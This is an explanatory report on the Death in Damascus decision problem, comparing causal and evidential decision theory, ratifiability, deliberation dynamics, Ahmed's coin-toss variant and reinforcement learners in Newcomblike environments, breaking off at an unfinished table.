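# The Death in Damascus problem and when it helps to choose at random

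## The story, the payoffs and the ideas needed to discuss them

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. A man must spend tomorrow in one of two cities. Death will wait for him in one of them, and has chosen which by reliably predicting where the man will be. The surer the man becomes that he will be in one city, the more reason he has to prefer the other. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the problem in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), and others have since used it to test rival theories of rational choice. It also raises the more practical question of whether choosing at random ever helps, which comes up in game theory and biology too.

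### The story and its sources

Gibbard and Harper begin with a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo. The next day, Death knocks at the door of the room where the man is hiding. The man protests that he thought Death would look for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see him there because he knew he was to find him in Aleppo.

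Gibbard and Harper turn this tale about fate into a decision problem by adding what the man knows. Death works from an appointment book of times and places, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly lists the city he will be in at the stated time. The entries are made weeks ahead from "highly reliable predictions". The man knows that the book has an entry for him for the next day. Whether he is in Damascus or Aleppo, he would take his presence there as strong evidence that the entry lists that city. Death is the *forecaster* in this problem, this report's term for whoever or whatever fixes a danger in advance from a prediction of the chooser's behaviour.

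In 1978, Gibbard and Harper traced the tale to Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, which John O'Hara quoted at the front of his novel *Appointment in Samarra* (1934), though they thought it was undoubtedly much older. In Maugham's speech, which also circulates on its own as *The Appointment in Samarra*, Death is a woman and the narrator. A merchant's servant comes back frightened from the market in Baghdad because Death jostled him and made what he took for a threatening gesture. He borrows a horse and flees to Samarra. The blog post *The reversal of Maugham's Samarra* quotes the closing lines, in which Death explains that she was only surprised to see him in Baghdad, since she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra. Her surprise shows that she is not all-knowing, as Kansas State University's *Study Guide to "The Appointment in Samarra"* points out, and Gibbard and Harper's forecaster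 need not be infallible either.

The older tale is in the Babylonian Talmud, tractate Sukkah, folio 53a. King Solomon notices that the Angel of Death is sad. The angel explains that he has orders to take two of Solomon's scribes, Elihoreph and Ahijah. Solomon hands the scribes over to the demons in his service and sends them to the district of Luz, where they die on arrival. The next day the angel is happy, because Solomon has sent the scribes to the place where the angel was supposed to collect them. Solomon draws the moral that a man's feet lead him to the place where he is wanted. The Kreuzberg Kollel's *Kollel Commentary on Sukkah 53* includes a translation which explains that Solomon chose Luz because the Angel of Death has no dominion there. This explanation is a gloss that appears neither in the Aramaic nor in the barer translation in Sefaria's *Angel of Death (primary)*.

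These tales differ from the problem Gibbard and Harper made out of them. In the Talmud the fatal place is Luz, whatever anyone does. The angel is sad because the scribes never go there, and would have stayed sad had Solomon left them in the palace. Flight is the mistake, and anyone who knew the plot could avoid it by staying put. Gibbard and Harper's man has no such way out, because if he stays in Damascus, his entry very probably reads Damascus.

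### The payoffs

Decision theorists measure how good an outcome is for the chooser by a number, its *utility*. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0. (The particular numbers do not matter, so long as survival gets the larger one.) There are two options and two possible entries in the book, which gives four outcomes:

| | The book reads Damascus | The book reads Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
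| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Each row is something the man can do, and each column is a state of the world that he cannot affect, because the entry has been in the book for weeks. Riding to Aleppo gives him evidence that Death is waiting there, since the features of the man that led the forecaster to write "Aleppo" also lead him to ride there. But the ride does not cause Death to be in Aleppo, just as a symptom can be evidence of a disease without causing it. Almost all the disagreement about the Damascus problem is over how much this kind of evidence should count in a choice.

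### Two ways to compute expected utility

The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. An obvious fix is to use the probability of passing *given that he studies*. But a conditional probability also reflects correlations between events that don't influence each other. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads should raise the probability of heads on the next toss, although the first toss doesn't affect the second.

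*Causal decision theory* is the view that one should take the option expected to bring about the best result, holding fixed what the choice does not cause. Its formula is

U(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s).

Here a is an option, s runs over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the probability of a state, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking a when s is the case. *Evidential decision theory* is the view that one should take the option whose choice would be the best news about the result. Its formula differs in one place:

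V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(a, s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state on the assumption that one takes the option.

The states in the causal formula must be matters that the choice cannot influence, so "I pass the exam" would not qualify for the student. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about might depend on what he does. In the Damascus case, the two possible entries in the book are enough. Gibbard and Harper instead weighted each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do a, then s would obtain", as Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. When s is already settled and the act cannot affect it, that probability is just P(s), and the two formulas agree.

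### Newcomb's problem, and what is different in Damascus

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which U and V rank the options differently. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A reliable forecaster has already predicted the agent's choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that the agent would take both.

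Suppose the forecaster is right nine times in ten, whichever choice the agent makes, and count utility in dollars. Then V(one box) is 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, while V(both boxes) is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. For the causal calculation, let p be the probability that the million is there. U(one box) is 1,000,000p and U(both boxes) is 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so a causal decision theorist takes both. Critics object that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrational people.

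In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist has a firm answer without knowing p, because one option is better whatever the forecaster predicted. In Damascus, neither option is always better. Staying is better if the book reads Aleppo, and leaving is better if it reads Damascus. If q is the probability that the book reads Aleppo, then U(stay) = 10q and U(go) = 10(1 − q), so the comparison depends entirely on q. But q changes with the man's opinion about what he is going to do.

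The evidential calculation does not change as he deliberates, but it does not help him much because it gives both cities the same value. With a forecaster who is right nine times in ten about either city, V(stay) = 0.1 × 10 = 1 and V(go) = 1.

### Plans, draws and ratifiable options

The man might decide by tossing a coin. A *plan* is the rule or the probabilities by which one chooses, and a *draw* is the particular outcome of the coin or other chance device. If the man resolves to stay on heads and leave on tails, that is his plan, and if the coin lands tails, tails is the draw. A forecaster who knows the man well might foresee the plan perfectly and still have no idea what the draw will be.

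A *mixed strategy* is a plan that assigns probabilities to the options and lets a chance device pick. A *pure option* is one taken without such a device, such as simply staying in Damascus. A man who is merely torn between the cities has not adopted a mixed strategy. He may think it 50 per cent likely that he will end up leaving, but no chance device is going to settle the matter, and a forecaster who understands him better than he understands himself may know how it will end. (Some philosophers do give a special standing to a *deliberation equilibrium*, a state of belief about one's own choice that further thinking about the options would not change.)

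The other idea we need is *ratifiability*. Richard Jeffrey brought it into the theory of individual choice in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, as Skyrms (1990) recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. An option or plan is ratifiable if it still looks best when you assume that you have settled on it. You test an option by supposing that you have decided to take it, adjusting your probabilities accordingly, and comparing all the options again by the causal formula.

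In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who has settled on this expects the opaque box to be empty, and would still rather have $1,000 than nothing. In Death in Damascus, whichever city the man settles on, he then expects to do better in the other. If he settles on staying, with the nine-in-ten forecaster, q falls to 0.1, so staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth 9. If he settles on Aleppo, the values swap. Schwarz calls the problem "unstable" because neither act is ratifiable.

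Tossing a fair coin can be ratifiable even though going straight to either city is not. If Death cannot predict how the coin will land, tossing it adds a third row to the table, with 5 in both columns, because wherever Death is waiting, the man has an even chance of being in the other city. Suppose he has settled on tossing and has no reason to think that Death would await a coin-tosser in one city rather than the other. Then q is one half and all three rows are worth 5, so tossing is tied for best, which is enough to make it ratifiable. But if Death were known to wait in Damascus for people who toss coins, a man who had settled on tossing would expect to do better by going straight to Aleppo, and tossing would not be ratifiable.

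### Why randomising normally gains nothing

Notice that the coin only tied. There is a general reason for this, and it makes many decision theorists suspicious of randomising altogether. Let a mixed strategy m pick Damascus with probability r and Aleppo with probability 1 − r, by a device whose draw is independent of where Death is. Its causal expected utility is

U(m) = r U(stay) + (1 − r) U(go).

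This is an average of two numbers, so it can't exceed the larger one. If staying is worth 3 and leaving is worth 7, tossing a fair coin to decide is worth 5, and the man should leave. If both are worth 5, tossing the coin is also worth 5, so he gains nothing by it. The argument works for any number of options and any probabilities. Most everyday choices are like this. If a medicine will probably work, for example, taking it is better than tossing a coin to decide.

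So randomising needs a special reason, one that the averaging argument leaves out. The argument uses the same q to evaluate the coin and the two cities, which is legitimate if the man's beliefs about Death stay fixed while he compares his options. Under the evidential formula, those beliefs change with the option he is evaluating. The chance that Death is in the other city is only one in ten given that the man will stay, and the same given that he will leave, but it is one half given that he will toss a coin, wherever the coin sends him. V(coin) is therefore 5, which cannot be an average of the cities' values because each city has a value of 1.

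A causal decision theorist need not be persuaded by this. *Dicing with death*, a commentary on a version in which the man can buy the use of a coin, supposes that he is completely undecided. He is already 50 per cent confident that he would survive if he stayed, and equally confident that he would survive if he left, so on this way of calculating, the coin does not improve his chances.

Whether it helps to toss a coin then depends partly on what the forecaster can predict. If Death can predict the result of the toss as well as the plan, he will be waiting in whichever city the coin selects, and V(coin) drops back to 1. It also depends on whether the chooser has a safe option, meaning one with the same payoff whatever Death predicted. Tossing the coin may be better than choosing either city but still worse than a modest, certain payoff.

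Whether choosing at random helps also depends on whose success is counted. Suppose that two travellers face a single Death, who is equally likely to be in either city. If they travel together, there is an even chance that both die. If each tosses a separate coin to choose a city, each still has an even chance of surviving, but the chance that both die falls to one in four. This does not quite defeat the averaging argument, because the travellers could guarantee one survivor by agreeing that one would stay and the other go. Separate coins are useful when they cannot make that agreement.

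## Two cities and a reliable forecaster

In the basic version of the problem, the ride to Aleppo is free, so neither city has an advantage. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) charges for the ride, which makes rival theories give different advice. A traveller in Damascus values her life at $1,000. She can stay for free or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She knows that Death predicts her actions perfectly, and that he made his prediction yesterday and can't change it.

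| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee | 999 | −1 |

### How the preference reverses

Let p be the traveller's probability that she will stay. Because she trusts the forecaster completely, p is also her probability that Death is in Damascus. The causal formula applies the same probabilities to both rows:

U(stay) = 1,000(1 − p)

U(flee) = 999p − (1 − p) = 1,000p − 1

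Suppose she starts out 90 per cent confident that she will stay. Then staying is worth 100 and fleeing is worth 899, so she should flee. But if this persuades her that she will probably leave, and her confidence that she will stay drops to 20 per cent, staying is worth 800 and fleeing only 199.

The two options are equally good when 1,000 − 1,000p = 1,000p − 1, which gives p = 1,001/2,000 = 0.5005. This balance point is close to one half because the $1 fare is small compared with the $1,000 value of her life. At this point Death is 0.001 more likely to be in Damascus than in Aleppo, and avoiding an extra one-in-a-thousand risk to a life worth $1,000 is worth exactly $1. In general, for a life worth L and a fare of c, the balance point is 1/2 + c/(2L). A fare of $200 would move it to 0.6, and if the fare were higher than the value of her life, she would never want to go, so there would be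 no balance point.

The solution for p, the traveller's probability of going to Damascus, changes little if Death is sometimes wrong. If Death is right nine times in ten, whichever city the traveller chooses, the traveller's probability that Death is in Damascus is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.5005 gives p = 0.5006.

### Deliberation as a process

Soares and Levinstein, following Joyce, argue that the traveller shouldn't just act on her first calculation, because its result is itself evidence. She thinks of herself as someone who takes the option that looks best, so when she finds that fleeing looks better, she has reason to think that she will flee and that Death is therefore in Aleppo. Her original figure of 0.9 didn't take this evidence into account. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, gives the general principle that a rational choice should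 rest on all the relevant beliefs one has at the time of choosing.

Brian Skyrms turned this into a model of deliberation, first in a 1982 article and then in his book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). At each moment the chooser assigns a probability to taking each option. The value of her present state of indecision is the average of the options' utilities, weighted by these probabilities. She then raises the probability of any option that looks better than this average, and recalculates. Skyrms says that rules of this kind "seek the good".

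There are many such rules. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives one as a rate of change, and it is easy to use in separate steps. Let C(a) be the amount by which option a beats the present state of indecision, or zero if it does not beat it. Then

new P(flee) = [k P(flee) + C(flee)] / [k + C(flee) + C(stay)],

where k is a positive number that sets how cautiously she changes her mind. The larger it is, the smaller the steps.

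At p = 0.9 her indecision is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 899 = 179.9. Fleeing is worth 719.1 more than this, and staying is worth less. With k = 1,000, her new probability of fleeing is (100 + 719.1)/1,719.1, or about 0.476, so p falls from 0.9 to 0.524. Fleeing still looks slightly better, and the next three steps take p to 0.511, 0.506 and 0.503, after which it continues to approach 0.5005.

A more impulsive traveller, with k = 100, never reaches the balance point. Her first step takes p from 0.9 to 0.11. Staying now looks much better, so her next step takes p back to 0.89, and she keeps swinging between roughly these two values forever. With these payoffs, swings near the balance point die away only if k is above about 250.

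The traveller always revises towards the balance point, because whichever city she leans towards looks worse, and the process settles if her steps are small enough that she does not keep jumping past that point. Armendt notes that continuous revision under a rule that seeks the good always converges in Death in Damascus, without oscillating. Revision in separate steps may oscillate, but it converges if the steps shrink suitably over time. Different rules of this kind lead her by different routes to the same final state, a deliberation equilibrium, because none of them lets her stop while one option still looks better than the other.

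### What she may do at the balance point

The traveller now has a stable opinion about what she will do, but she still has to go to one of the two cities. The causal formula assigns a value of 499.5 to each city and, by the averaging argument, to every mixture of them.

James Joyce, in his 2012 article *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, concludes that she may stay, flee, or toss a mental coin of any bias. Before she acts, though, she must take into account all freely available evidence, including the evidence of her own calculations. Once she has done so, no option is better than any other. Armendt, too, describes the remaining choice as breaking a tie.

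Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, begins from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. A traveller who firmly resolves to stay can foresee this, because once she has resolved she will wish she were leaving. At the balance point she has no such preference. As Soares and Levinstein read him, Arntzenius thinks that causal decision theory determines what she should believe about her own action, but not which action is rational. Joyce, by contrast, holds that a traveller who stays has chosen rationally, although his view also does not favour either city.

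Soares and Levinstein want the causal chooser to do something definite, so they assume that she tosses a coin whose bias matches her beliefs and stays with probability 0.5005. Their reasons are that Joyce and Arntzenius both allow her to do this and that it keeps her beliefs accurate over time. If she often faced such problems and stayed in nine cases out of ten, she would be wrong to think herself only 50.05 per cent likely to stay. This is a good argument against ignoring one's own habits. It also counts somewhat against Joyce, because a traveller who always stayed, as he permits, would eventually learn that she does so, and the two options would no longer be tied. But the argument concerns long-run frequencies, so it does not show that someone who faces Death once has to toss a coin.

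There are other doubts about mixing. The reference entry *Death in Damascus* points out that every plan looks equally good at the balance point, so a causal decision theorist needs an extra rule to pick the mixture that matches her beliefs. She may also reconsider a second later, because once she notices that she is on the road to Aleppo, she has every reason to turn back. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius and David Wallace's account of mixed decisions relies on an incorrect way of computing expected utility in many of these cases. He tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which describes a similar process of deliberation.

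Richard Jeffrey's ratifiability test rules out both cities, but William Harper observed in a 1986 article on mixed strategies that a 50–50 mixture of the two passes the test in the symmetric problem.

The same holds of the $1 version with the probabilities slightly adjusted. Suppose that the traveller's probability that Death is in Damascus matches the probability with which her plan sends her there. If she settles on staying with probability 0.6, staying outright is worth 400 and fleeing outright is worth 599, so she would rather drop the plan and flee. If she settles on 0.4, she would rather drop it and stay. Only at 0.5005 does she have no reason to abandon the plan. This gives the mixture a distinction that Joyce's tie does not. At the balance point, all the options have the same value, but the matching mixture is the only one she could settle on without coming to prefer something else.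 Khan makes this point about a version in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. (Khan gives the probability of fleeing there as 0.474, but the payoffs in the article, with a forecaster who is right 99 times in 100, make it 0.449. The higher figure is what one gets from a perfect forecaster by scoring a death in Aleppo as 0 instead of −1.)

However, she may not be able to choose at random. Paul Weirich imagined a Death who would know if the man had used a mixed strategy and would break off his other appointments to find him. Armendt replies that forbidding or penalising mixed strategies adds a restriction from outside the problem, though he also warns against "solving" a decision problem by giving the chooser more options than she had. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death also foresees how the coin will land.

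According to Khan, Gibbard and Harper thought instability was the right answer, and that causal decision theory was correct to endorse neither city because neither choice is ratifiable. Armendt defends a similar attitude to the theory's verdicts during deliberation. Fleeing is the right advice for someone who is 90 per cent sure she will stay, and staying becomes the right advice once she has accepted the first advice and expects to flee. On this view, we make a mistake only if we hold the theory to its first recommendation after the beliefs behind it have changed. That seems right as a defence of the theory's consistency, but it doesn't much help a traveller decide whether to leave.

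### The evidential verdict, and whether self-knowledge alters it

In the evidential calculation, Death is certainly in Damascus given that the traveller stays, so V(stay) = 0. He is certainly in Aleppo given that she flees, so V(flee) = −1. She should therefore stay and save the dollar. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reaches the same verdict in a formal model where survival is worth 1,000 points and the journey subtracts a tenth of a point. Nobody can avoid an omniscient Death, so the traveller can save only the cost of the trip.

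Evidential decision theory still recommends staying if Death sometimes errs, provided he is equally reliable about both cities. Suppose a life is worth $1,000 and the fare is $1. If Death is right nine times in ten about either city, V(stay) is 100 and V(flee) is 99. But if he were right about 90 per cent of the people who stay and only 89 per cent of those who leave, V(flee) would be 109, and the theory would recommend fleeing. It recommends fleeing whenever Death's reliability is more than a tenth of a percentage point lower for those who leave.

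Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a thoughtful evidential decision theorist would reason in this way. Ellery Eells argued that she would not. Suppose that a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of the gene. But the gene can influence a deliberate decision to smoke only through the smoker's beliefs and desires, and if she already knows these, her decision gives her no further evidence about the gene. In symbols, P(S | A and T) = P(S | T), where T is a full description of her beliefs and desires, A is the act and S is the state of the world. An evidential decision theorist who knew T would therefore use the same probabilities for every option, as a causal decision theorist does. This is the "metatickle" defence, named by analogy with a tickle that would tell you directly whether you had the gene.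 Jeffrey had a related idea, that the ability to foresee one's own choice removes the evidence, but he did not rely on the claim about common causes.

Simon Huttegger has combined this idea with Skyrms's model. In his account, the chooser grows more confident as she deliberates that she will choose the option with the higher evidential value. Meanwhile, as she comes to know her own mind, her estimates of P(S | A) for the different acts move closer together until they are equal. In Newcomb's problem, she always ends up taking both boxes, as causal decision theorists recommend.

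Khan shows that the method does not produce a similar agreement in Damascus. The simplest assumption is that the two estimates meet halfway. For the $1 version, let s be the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f her probability that he is in Aleppo given that she flees. Then

V(stay) − V(flee) = 1,000(s + f) − 999.

If s and f approach each other at the same speed, their sum stays the same, and so does the difference in value between staying and fleeing. With a perfect forecaster, s starts at 0 and f at 1, both end at 0.5, and staying is worth exactly $1 more throughout. With a forecaster who is right about 95 per cent of stayers but only 80 per cent of leavers, s + f is 0.85, and fleeing is worth more throughout. On this assumption, greater self-knowledge never changes what the evidential decision theorist does or leads her to the causal decision theorist's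 mixture.

She would finish at the mixture only if she adjusted s and f at exactly the right relative speeds, a requirement that Khan reasonably finds forced. If she adjusted only s until it matched f, she would end up nearly certain that Death was in Aleppo, so she would stay. If she adjusted only f, she would end up nearly certain that he was in Damascus, so she would flee.

Even when self-knowledge doesn't change the traveller's decision, it changes what she expects in a strange way. She valued staying at 0 at first and now values it at 500, because she thinks she has an even chance of surviving a forecaster who is never wrong. Huttegger allows that deliberation sometimes cannot remove the evidence, such as when the chooser thinks the forecaster knows more than she does about how she decides. A traveller who has learned that Death is a perfect predictor has good reason to think she is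 in such a case, so the plain evidential calculation seems the better guide to this problem.

### Dying on every branch

The causal chooser dies in whichever city her mental coin selects, and going to Aleppo also costs her a dollar. Soares and Levinstein object that she sometimes pays this dollar to flee although she is sure to die in Aleppo. Causal decision theorists can truthfully say that she would have lived if she had gone to the other city. Soares and Levinstein call this "cold comfort", since she knew beforehand that she would die wherever she went. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets the value of her life at $1,000,000 and the fare at $1,000, attributes her mistake to reasoning as though Death could predict all of her behaviour except this final decision.

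The causal chooser dies, but so does everyone else in this problem. The evidential and functional decision theorists both stay in Damascus to save the fare, and die there. A way of choosing can hardly be faulted for failing to save someone whom no available choice would have saved. The causal chooser also had no information that favoured one city over the other. In the symmetric problem, where neither city costs anything, this is a complete defence, because she could not have foreseen that any other choice would be better.

 

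The fare is harder to defend. With a perfect forecaster, only two outcomes can occur, dying in Damascus for nothing and dying in Aleppo for $1, and the traveller can see in advance that the first is better. Causal decision theorists answer that this is the wrong comparison. They argue that if she is confident that Death is in Damascus, she should expect to live if she leaves, so staying would mean giving up her life to save a dollar. The disagreement is about whether she should compare the outcomes that can occur, given how good the forecaster is, or the outcomes that her act would bring about with Death's location held fixed. The fact that she dies does not settle this. The complaint about the fare also applies mainly to the chooser who tosses the matching coin, since Joyce would permit her to stay and keep her dollar, although planning to stay would make her prefer Aleppo.

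A bet makes the objection harder to dismiss. In *Death in Damascus*, the traveller can also buy, at the moment she chooses a city, a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. If she calculates at the balance point that she has about an even chance of living, the ticket seems worth about $5.50, so she buys it. She then dies, having lost her dollar. Once she has chosen and sees that the ticket is worthless, a bookmaker could even buy it back for a cent before she dies and keep the other 99 cents. The reply that nothing could have saved her fails here, because she could have kept her dollar by declining the ticket. A causal decision theorist has to either accept the loss or explain why the traveller should rely on her estimated chance of survival when choosing a city but not when deciding whether to bet.

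### Learning by trial and error

Skyrms's traveller makes only one choice and revises her opinions by thinking. A computer program can do something similar by facing the problem thousands of times and learning from the results. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) studies this case. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, normally in an environment that responds only to its actions. In this paper, the environment also responds to the program's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In this report's terms, the policy is the plan and the action is the draw. The paper's everyday example is the self-driving car. Human drivers who know that a type of car is cautious may cut in front of it more often, whatever that car does on the day.

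In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, surviving gives a reward of 10 and dying gives 0. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the learner does, but he does not know which city the learner will draw. A learner that goes to Aleppo with probability x therefore expects a reward of 20x(1 − x) per round. Always choosing the same city gives 0, and an even mixture gives the maximum, 5. Mixing therefore helps in this version, unlike in Soares and Levinstein's, where Death has already foreseen the traveller's coin toss. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for software, because anyone with the source code may be able to work out the probabilities while the program can still act pseudo-randomly.

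They looked at *value-based* learners, which estimate the average reward from each action and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. Their central theorem is that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate when its policy converges, and that in the long run it chooses only actions with the highest estimates. Suppose the policy converged while still giving some probability to an action that was worse than another under that same policy. The learner would eventually detect the difference and shift towards the better action, so the policy would not have converged after all.

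In Newcomb's problem, the most profitable policy is to take one box, but the only ratifiable policy is to take both, so a value-based learner cannot converge to the policy that would earn it the most. In Death in Damascus, choosing each city with equal probability is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one, but the learner may still fail to converge to it.

An *epsilon-greedy* learner, a common design, takes the action with the highest estimated payoff almost all the time and tries the alternatives with a small probability, epsilon, which shrinks as it learns. Because it never mixes evenly, its policy never converges in Death in Damascus if it keeps exploring. While it favours Damascus, Death is nearly always there, so the estimate for Damascus falls until Aleppo looks better. Then the same thing happens in Aleppo. If it explores one time in a hundred, by choosing the other city,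 it earns an average of about 0.2 per round instead of the 5 it would earn by mixing evenly. It may still visit each city half the time overall, but this does not help, because Death can tell which city it currently favours.

A *softmax* learner is better suited to the problem. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated reward and β is a "temperature" that falls over time. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly whatever the estimates are, but at a low temperature even a small difference between them makes it choose one action much more often. It can therefore keep choosing at random between the two cities as the temperature falls, as long as its estimates for them stay close enough together.

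Bell and colleagues tested this on an asymmetric version in which dying in Aleppo gives 5 instead of 0. If x is again the probability of going to Aleppo, Damascus is worth 10x and Aleppo is worth 10 − 5x, which are equal at x = 2/3. This is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average reward of 6.67. The asymmetry helps because in the symmetric problem it would be hard to tell a learner that had found the even mixture from one that chose evenly only because its temperature was still too high.

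The temperature in round n was n to the power of −α, so a larger α means faster cooling. Bell and colleagues ran the learner 20,000 times for each value of α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 times for each of the more finely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as successful if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. (A learner that always went to Aleppo would have an estimate of about 5.) The learner reliably found the mixture when the cooling was slow enough. The success rate also had a kink at α = 0.5, which they believe is genuine. A learner that cools too fast commits to a city before its estimates have settled, which closely resembles how a traveller in Skyrms's model overshoots the balance point when she changes her mind in steps that are too large.

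A softmax learner may fail to converge even if it cools slowly. Every problem of this kind has a ratifiable policy if the rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture that a softmax learner moves away from whenever it gets close. They proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. They also suspect, based only on simulations, that softmax learners fail to converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent uses the learner's own probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning.

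These failures come from assigning values to separate actions when the reward depends on the whole plan. One remedy is to assign values to plans instead. Bell and colleagues note that earlier researchers had studied learners that do this, and that they usually converge to the plan with the highest evidential expected utility among those considered. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem, in which the environment can simulate the learner and respond to what the learner would have done. They argue that a learner needs to reflect on its own behaviour to do well on average across many such environments, and they propose measuring this ability by testing learners in a set of these environments.

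The most recent attempt at scoring whole plans is *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). Their program takes a finite list of policies, including mixed ones, calculates the expected reward of each in the worst case it considers possible, and picks the policy with the best result. They report optimal behaviour in both the symmetric and the asymmetric Death in Damascus, but only in one sentence and without separate figures. In problems of this type, they gave the program the full table of rewards and the forecaster's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Their result shows that a program can calculate the right mixture when it is told how Death behaves. Bell and colleagues set a harder task, in which the learner had to discover the mixture from its rewards.

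## A coin that Death cannot predict

A mental coin is no use to the traveller if Death can foresee how it will land. In *Dicing with Death* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a better one. For a small fee, a merchant in Damascus will toss a fair coin that sends her to Aleppo on heads and keeps her in Damascus on tails. Death has already predicted whether she will accept, but he can't predict the toss, because it is truly random. Ahmed thinks she should obviously pay. Causal decision theory never tells her to, so he concludes that the theory is false.

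### Why causal decision theory never recommends the coin

Let survival be worth 10, death 0, and the fee some positive amount c. Riding to Aleppo is free. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces Ahmed's table, which has four states because the coin can land either way wherever Death is waiting:

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
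|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | −c | 10 − c | 10 − c | −c |

Lu argues that the states can include the result of the toss even if the traveller does not pay for it, because the merchant can toss the coin anyway. Splitting a state by a fact that makes no difference to an option also leaves that option's expected utility unchanged, so the extra columns do not affect the values of the two cities.

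Let q be the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo. The causal formula gives

U(stay) = 10q

U(go) = 10(1 − q)

U(coin) = 5 − c

The coin's value does not depend on q. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, while the coin is worth less than 5. The coin is therefore never her best option, whatever she believes about where Death is. If the coin beats staying, for example, 10q is less than 5 − c, so going to Aleppo is worth more than 5 + c.

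This is the averaging argument with a fee subtracted. Further deliberation can't rescue the coin, because deliberating changes only q.

Suppose Death is right nine times in ten about people who choose a city for themselves. About ten in a hundred travellers who refuse the coin survive, compared with about fifty in a hundred who buy it. A causal decision theorist can reply that every buyer had a better option that cost nothing. The buyers who lived could have gone to the same city without paying, and the ones who died would have lived in the other city. That is true, but none of them knew beforehand which city was safe, and people who choose for themselves are wrong nine times in ten.

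### What the coin is worth on the evidential view

An evidential decision theorist buys the coin if it is cheap enough. Let a be the probability that Death correctly predicts someone who chooses a city without the coin, and assume it is the same for both cities. Then

V(stay) = V(go) = 10(1 − a)

V(coin) = 5 − c

so she should buy whenever c is less than 10a − 5. When a is 0.9, she should pay any fee below 4. Against a perfect forecaster the limit is 5, half the value of her life, and against one who merely guesses she should pay nothing. If Death is better at predicting one city than the other, she should compare the coin with the city where he is less reliable. Suppose he is right about 90 per cent of the people who stay but only 70 per cent of those who leave. Leaving is then worth 3, and the coin is worth buying only for less than 2.

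The formula holds wherever Death waits for people who buy the coin. Even if he always waits in Damascus, a fair coin will still save half of them.

It also shows that the dispute does not depend on a supernatural forecaster. If Death is right only six times in ten, the coin is still worth buying on the evidential view for any fee below 1, while causal decision theory rejects it at any price. This matters because some replies to Ahmed rely on how strange Death's powers are.

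### Can Death foresee how indecision ends?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, answered Ahmed in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He thinks Ahmed leaves out what happens when a causal decision theorist deliberates. She ends up evenly undecided between the cities, as she would without the merchant, and certain that she won't buy the coin. Something other than deliberation then has to break the tie, and the result is a matter of chance from her point of view. Schwarz quotes William Harper's remark that such a person "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". Since her choice is already random in this sense, she has no reason to pay for the merchant's coin.

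Whether the free coin is as good as the merchant's depends on what Death can foresee. Schwarz works through the four combinations, assuming that Death is otherwise never wrong. The average payoffs are:

| Can Death foresee the merchant's coin? | Can Death foresee how indecision ends? | Causal chooser | Evidential chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
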